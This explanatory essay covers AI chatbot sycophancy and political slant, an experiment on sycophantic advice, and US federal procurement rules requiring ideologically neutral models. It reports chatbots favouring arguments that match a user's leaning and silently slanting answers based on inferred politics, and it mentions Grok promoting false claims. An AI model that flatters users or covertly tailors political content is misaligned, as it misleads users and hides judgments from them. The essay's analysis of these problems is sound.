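Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) surveyed experts for *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, and 82% predicted that advice favoring a user's existing view would polarize people. The researchers then had 1,500 people make decisions in 30 kinds of task, including investing money, sharing it with a stranger and judging public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, some then talked to a chatbot, and all made a final choice.

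The chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it supported the participant's leaning. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Accuracy also improved on tasks with a right answer. The likely reason is that the chatbot still told people things they hadn't considered.

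When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, the benefit shrank, and participants' choices were no longer detectably closer together than without a chat. Participants also found this version less useful and less enjoyable. Sycophancy therefore did harm, but at the chatbot's usual level, the benefit of the information outweighed it. The experiment didn't test a chatbot without sycophancy, which might have brought people's choices even closer together.

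This is good news about AI advice in general, but weaker evidence about politics, because most of the tasks were not political and the researchers measured the distance between people with different initial leanings, not between parties. They also mention an earlier study of four highly polarized political issues, in which standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes. Personalization may therefore be less dangerous than many people fear, but that doesn't settle whether users should know about it.

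### What users can know and contest

A model may present a viewpoint because the user requested it, because the model inferred that the user would like it, or because its maker declared it as the model's viewpoint. The same conservative answer on tariffs could come about in any of these ways.

| | Requested | Inferred | Declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user know about it? | Yes | Usually not | Yes, if they saw an accurate label |
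| How can the user avoid it? | Ask for another view | Turn off memory, which may not be enough | Use another model |
| How can outsiders check it? | Make the same request | Obtain the user's history or imitate it | Ask the model the same questions |

Users have the most control when they request a viewpoint, since they can ask for the opposing case a minute later. But they can't tell whether the model represents a view faithfully, especially one they don't share. People who hold the view need to test the model and say where it gets them wrong. A model with a declared viewpoint needs the same testing, but critics can also hold its maker to that public claim.

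An inferred viewpoint is the hardest for a user to contest. If a user compares one answer with memory on and one with memory off, most of the difference may be chance, and the Princeton researchers needed 160 accounts to find a pattern. The user also has no stated assumption to dispute, because the answers never include a line such as "I assumed you were a Republican." An inferred viewpoint is therefore a hidden slant, even if the company advertises that its chatbot remembers people.

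Developers could reduce the problem by ignoring what they know about a user's politics unless the user asks for a tailored answer. Other personal details would still be useful. Someone asking how a tax proposal affects them may want the chatbot to remember their income, but not to guess which party they support and leave out the arguments they would dislike.

Companies also need to keep chatbots from assuming that users hold the viewpoints they ask for. A student might ask for the strongest case against immigration for a school debate, and the chatbot could store this as a sign of the student's opinions. Months later, it might slant its answer to an ordinary question about border policy against immigration, although the student had asked for that viewpoint only once.

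## United States rules that permit a disclosed slant

The United States government's rules for buying AI also depend on whether a user asked for a slant or can see it. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which limits which language models federal agencies may buy. It binds the agencies directly, and sellers have to accept its terms in their contracts. It doesn't cover chatbots that companies offer to the public, and Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" them.

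Under the order, models must follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires them to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user prompted those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

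One of Trump's examples was an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. People who asked for a picture of a pope had not requested that change and got no explanation for it.

### What sellers must document

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to carry out the order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies. His memo of December 11, 2025 repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every seller of a language model for at least four things:

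- a policy on acceptable uses
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes the training process, known risks and test scores
- tutorials or other guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

For riskier uses, such as a public chatbot, agencies can also ask for the system prompt, content filters and bias test results. They should avoid demanding a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The memo exempts national security systems and models under free open-source licenses, though Vought encouraged agencies to check those too.

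Agencies should make compliance a condition of payment so they can end a contract if the seller refuses to fix a violation. Under the order, the seller then pays for removing the model. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

Vought did not set a passing score or say how to measure neutrality. He mentioned pairs of political prompts as one possible test, the method Anthropic had published a month earlier.

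### Four models under the order

Suppose an agency gives its staff a chatbot, and an employee asks whether Congress should raise the minimum wage. The table shows how both parts of the neutrality principle apply to four kinds of model.

| Model | Is it a neutral tool? | Did the user request the slant, or can they see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral assistant | Yes | There is no intended slant |
| Steerable model with a neutral default | Yes, by default | Yes, the user requests it |
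| Declared-viewpoint model | No | Yes, if the label is easy to see |
| Model with a deliberate hidden slant | No | No |

The declared-viewpoint model is the hardest case. If a model labeled "progressive" recommends a higher minimum wage, the employee can see where the judgment comes from, but the model is still not a nonpartisan tool. However, another passage of the order describes the neutrality principle as a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments" and lets sellers meet it by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. On that reading, an agency could buy an openly partisan model. Both readings are defensible, but an agency that wants one chatbot for its whole staff has little reason to rely on the more permissive one.

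The order is also weaker against hidden slant than it looks, because it bans only judgments that developers encode intentionally. If the chatbot's answers favor a higher minimum wage because of the text it was trained on, its developer may not have violated the ban. Slant from training text is probably the most common kind in current models. An agency could still object that the chatbot isn't neutral, but the word "manipulate" in the neutrality requirement suggests that this requirement is also about intent.

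The phrase "readily accessible to the end user" leaves another gap. Sellers give most of their documents to the agency's purchasing staff, and a system prompt in a contract file doesn't inform a veteran who asks a chatbot about benefits. Even a notice that the veteran sees may not help much if it only warns that AI can be biased, since such general warnings did not reduce persuasion in experiments.

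For the government's own use, the wording favors a model that is neutral by default and gives other perspectives on request. Companies can still offer the public models with a declared viewpoint, even if they also supply the government.

### What agencies did in 2026

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers in May, includes a stricter contract clause. Under the clause, a model's default responses may not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint without a user's "explicit request for a particular perspective". The letter's definitions include the exception for readily accessible judgments, but the clause does not. A chatbot that is partisan by default would therefore not comply even if its slant were labeled, but a neutral model that adopts a perspective when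 the user asks for it would.

The Department of Energy's clause also covers unintended slant, because it forbids a model to "systematically favor or disfavor" any side, whatever the developer intended. Sellers must test for bias with government-approved questions and fix any problems at their own expense. If they don't, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract. Read literally, the ban on disadvantaging any viewpoint would protect the view that vaccines contain microchips. The truth-seeking principle should prevent that, but the clause has no rule for when the two principles conflict.

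The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programs for the whole government, moved in the opposite direction. It published two drafts of a contract clause, then a final version that took effect on October 19, 2026. The table draws on Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), and Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

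| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the model follows both principles | Ensure that it does | "Reasonable efforts" to make it answer factual questions accurately and objectively |
| Seller's liability for removal costs | No cap | A cap set for each contract | 25% of the affected order |
| Government testing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

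On a $2 million order, a seller whose model failed would owe at most $500,000 for its removal.

Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those with major objections to the June draft, including its "unbiased AI principles". That phrase has mostly disappeared from the final clause, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments.

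Neutrality still matters in GSA contracts, though. Will reports that the government can run automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and can suspend a model at any time. The word "unsolicited" again protects slant that a user requests. A conservative chatbot that volunteered its opinion on the minimum wage could fail such a test even if it were clearly labeled as conservative.

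The Pentagon followed on October 20 with sample contract language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance with the White House rules is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risks of a purchase. A company that sells to the Energy Department, the GSA and the Pentagon may therefore face three different versions of neutrality.

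### Who judges neutrality

The case for the rules is strongest where people can't choose their chatbot. Someone who dislikes the politics of Gab's Arya can use another product, but someone applying for disability benefits has to use whatever chatbot the agency provides. Taxpayers of both parties also pay for the agency's chatbot. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticizes the rules but welcomes the aim of nonpartisan AI in government.

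Critics doubt that this government will apply the rules evenly. Brookings argues that the White House is pressing companies to move toward conservative beliefs "under the guise of neutrality". The order gives this claim some support. Conservatives oppose every ideology it names, and its definition of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. An assistant that fairly summarized research on unconscious bias in hiring could arguably violate the order. Later documents dropped the reference to DEI, but the order has not changed.

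The pressure showed little sign of working in 2025. When Brookings tested chatbots that autumn, Grok was the only mainstream one that had moved noticeably to the right, and Elon Musk had his own reasons for changing it. But those tests came before Vought's memo, so they can't show how companies responded to the contract terms.

Grok is also the best test of whether the government enforces its rules against political allies. Hickok's organization and others complained to Vought's office that Grok had promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. As of March 2026, the government was still expanding its use of Grok, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than 3 million people. A White House official had told senators that the repercussions for selling an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok found no sign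 of them. The government may be lax with all vendors instead of favoring Grok, since only a penalty against a left-leaning model would show a double standard.

Hickok also objects that sellers evaluate their own models, that complaints about bad answers go to the seller, and that agencies need to revise existing contracts only where practicable. xAI's contract runs for 18 months from September 2025 and charges each agency 42 cents. The GSA may run its own tests, which answers part of this criticism but makes the government the judge of what counts as ideological. Pullin and colleagues note that under the June draft, the GSA did not have to reveal its test questions unless it acted against a seller. Keeping the questions secret stops companies from training their models to pass, but outsiders then cannot check whether the test is slanted. Publishing old questions after each round and having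 people from both parties rate the answers would reduce both problems.

### Companies' speech rights

AI companies can also argue that the First Amendment protects their choices about a model's output. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court wrote that it was not the government's job to "un-bias" private expression. A law requiring every chatbot to be neutral would face that objection.

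The objection is weaker against purchasing rules, because a buyer can decide what to buy. An agency that orders a neutral guide to Medicare doesn't censor the publisher by rejecting a partisan one. But the government can't use its money to control what a company says elsewhere. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required American groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution if they received federal money to fight AIDS abroad.

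A company that sells agencies a neutral version of its model and keeps a progressive one for the public should therefore face fairly little risk. The risk grows if two versions cost too much to build, because federal contract terms would then shape the answers everyone gets. It would also grow if officials rejected a neutral government model because they disliked the company's public one.

Government pressure outside procurement raises the speech problem more sharply. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta over possible consumer deception, because chatbots had allegedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. A neutral assistant probably wouldn't have ranked the presidents at all. But when a Republican official investigates unflattering answers about a Republican president, companies have a reason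 to flatter that president, which is also a slant. The Federal Trade Commission's proposal on undisclosed ideological objectives is closer to the order's exception, since an honest label would satisfy the proposal.

### When a user asks what to think

The exception also affects what a chatbot should do when someone asks it for political direction. Andrew Hall discusses this in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, which he wrote a week after Vought's memo. His example is a user who asks whether states should restrict gender-affirming care for minors, reads a balanced summary, and then asks what to think.

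Hall considers three responses. The chatbot could search the user's history, see that they care about transgender rights, and quietly give them the best case against restrictions. The user might then never hear about evidence that some treatments may harm children, or about the tighter guidelines in several European countries. The chatbot could also refuse, which Hall thinks won't last because users dislike it. Or it could offer a menu, such as an analysis from an LGBTQ rights perspective or a conservative one, and let the user pick. Hall favors the menu because the user knowingly chooses the slant.

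He worries that the federal guidance encourages chatbots to infer what users want. The wording doesn't require this, and it is hard to reconcile with personalizing answers without telling the user. A user who mentioned transgender rights months ago has not asked for a one-sided answer today, and can't readily see that they are getting one. The Energy Department's clause rules out such personalization more clearly because it requires an explicit request.

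Hall's case against refusal is less convincing. Google's Gemma refused to take a position on abortion with anyone, so a company can keep to that policy. A chatbot can also help without giving a verdict or adopting a partisan voice. It could ask how the user weighs parents' authority, a teenager's wishes and uncertain medical evidence, then explain which policies fit those priorities.

Hall's own research is also in some tension with the menu. In his survey with Westwood and Grimmer, Democrats and Republicans both rated unslanted answers highest, which suggests many people would be content with the balanced summary. Hall acknowledges that users may say they want neutrality and still enjoy a chatbot that agrees with them. If so, many would pick their own side from the menu every time. They would know what they had chosen, but they wouldn't hear more of the other side's arguments.

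Hall built a small web app that gives a neutral answer first and offers partisan ones after it. He sketched two other designs. One shows answers from different perspectives side by side, which makes the opposing case hard to miss but takes longer to read. The other asks users to choose a perspective before they start. That is a nuisance because most conversations aren't political, and people may forget what they chose.

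A company that writes the partisan voices itself could produce caricatures. Hall suggests working with political groups, using politicians' published texts and speeches, or letting outsiders submit their own versions. (He discloses consulting income from Meta, which makes AI models, and from the investment firm a16z crypto.) Having the groups approve their own voices seems the best protection against caricature, though factions within each party or movement would disagree about the result. Open submissions would include more of those factions, but the company would have to rank the submissions, and most users would probably pick from the top of the list.
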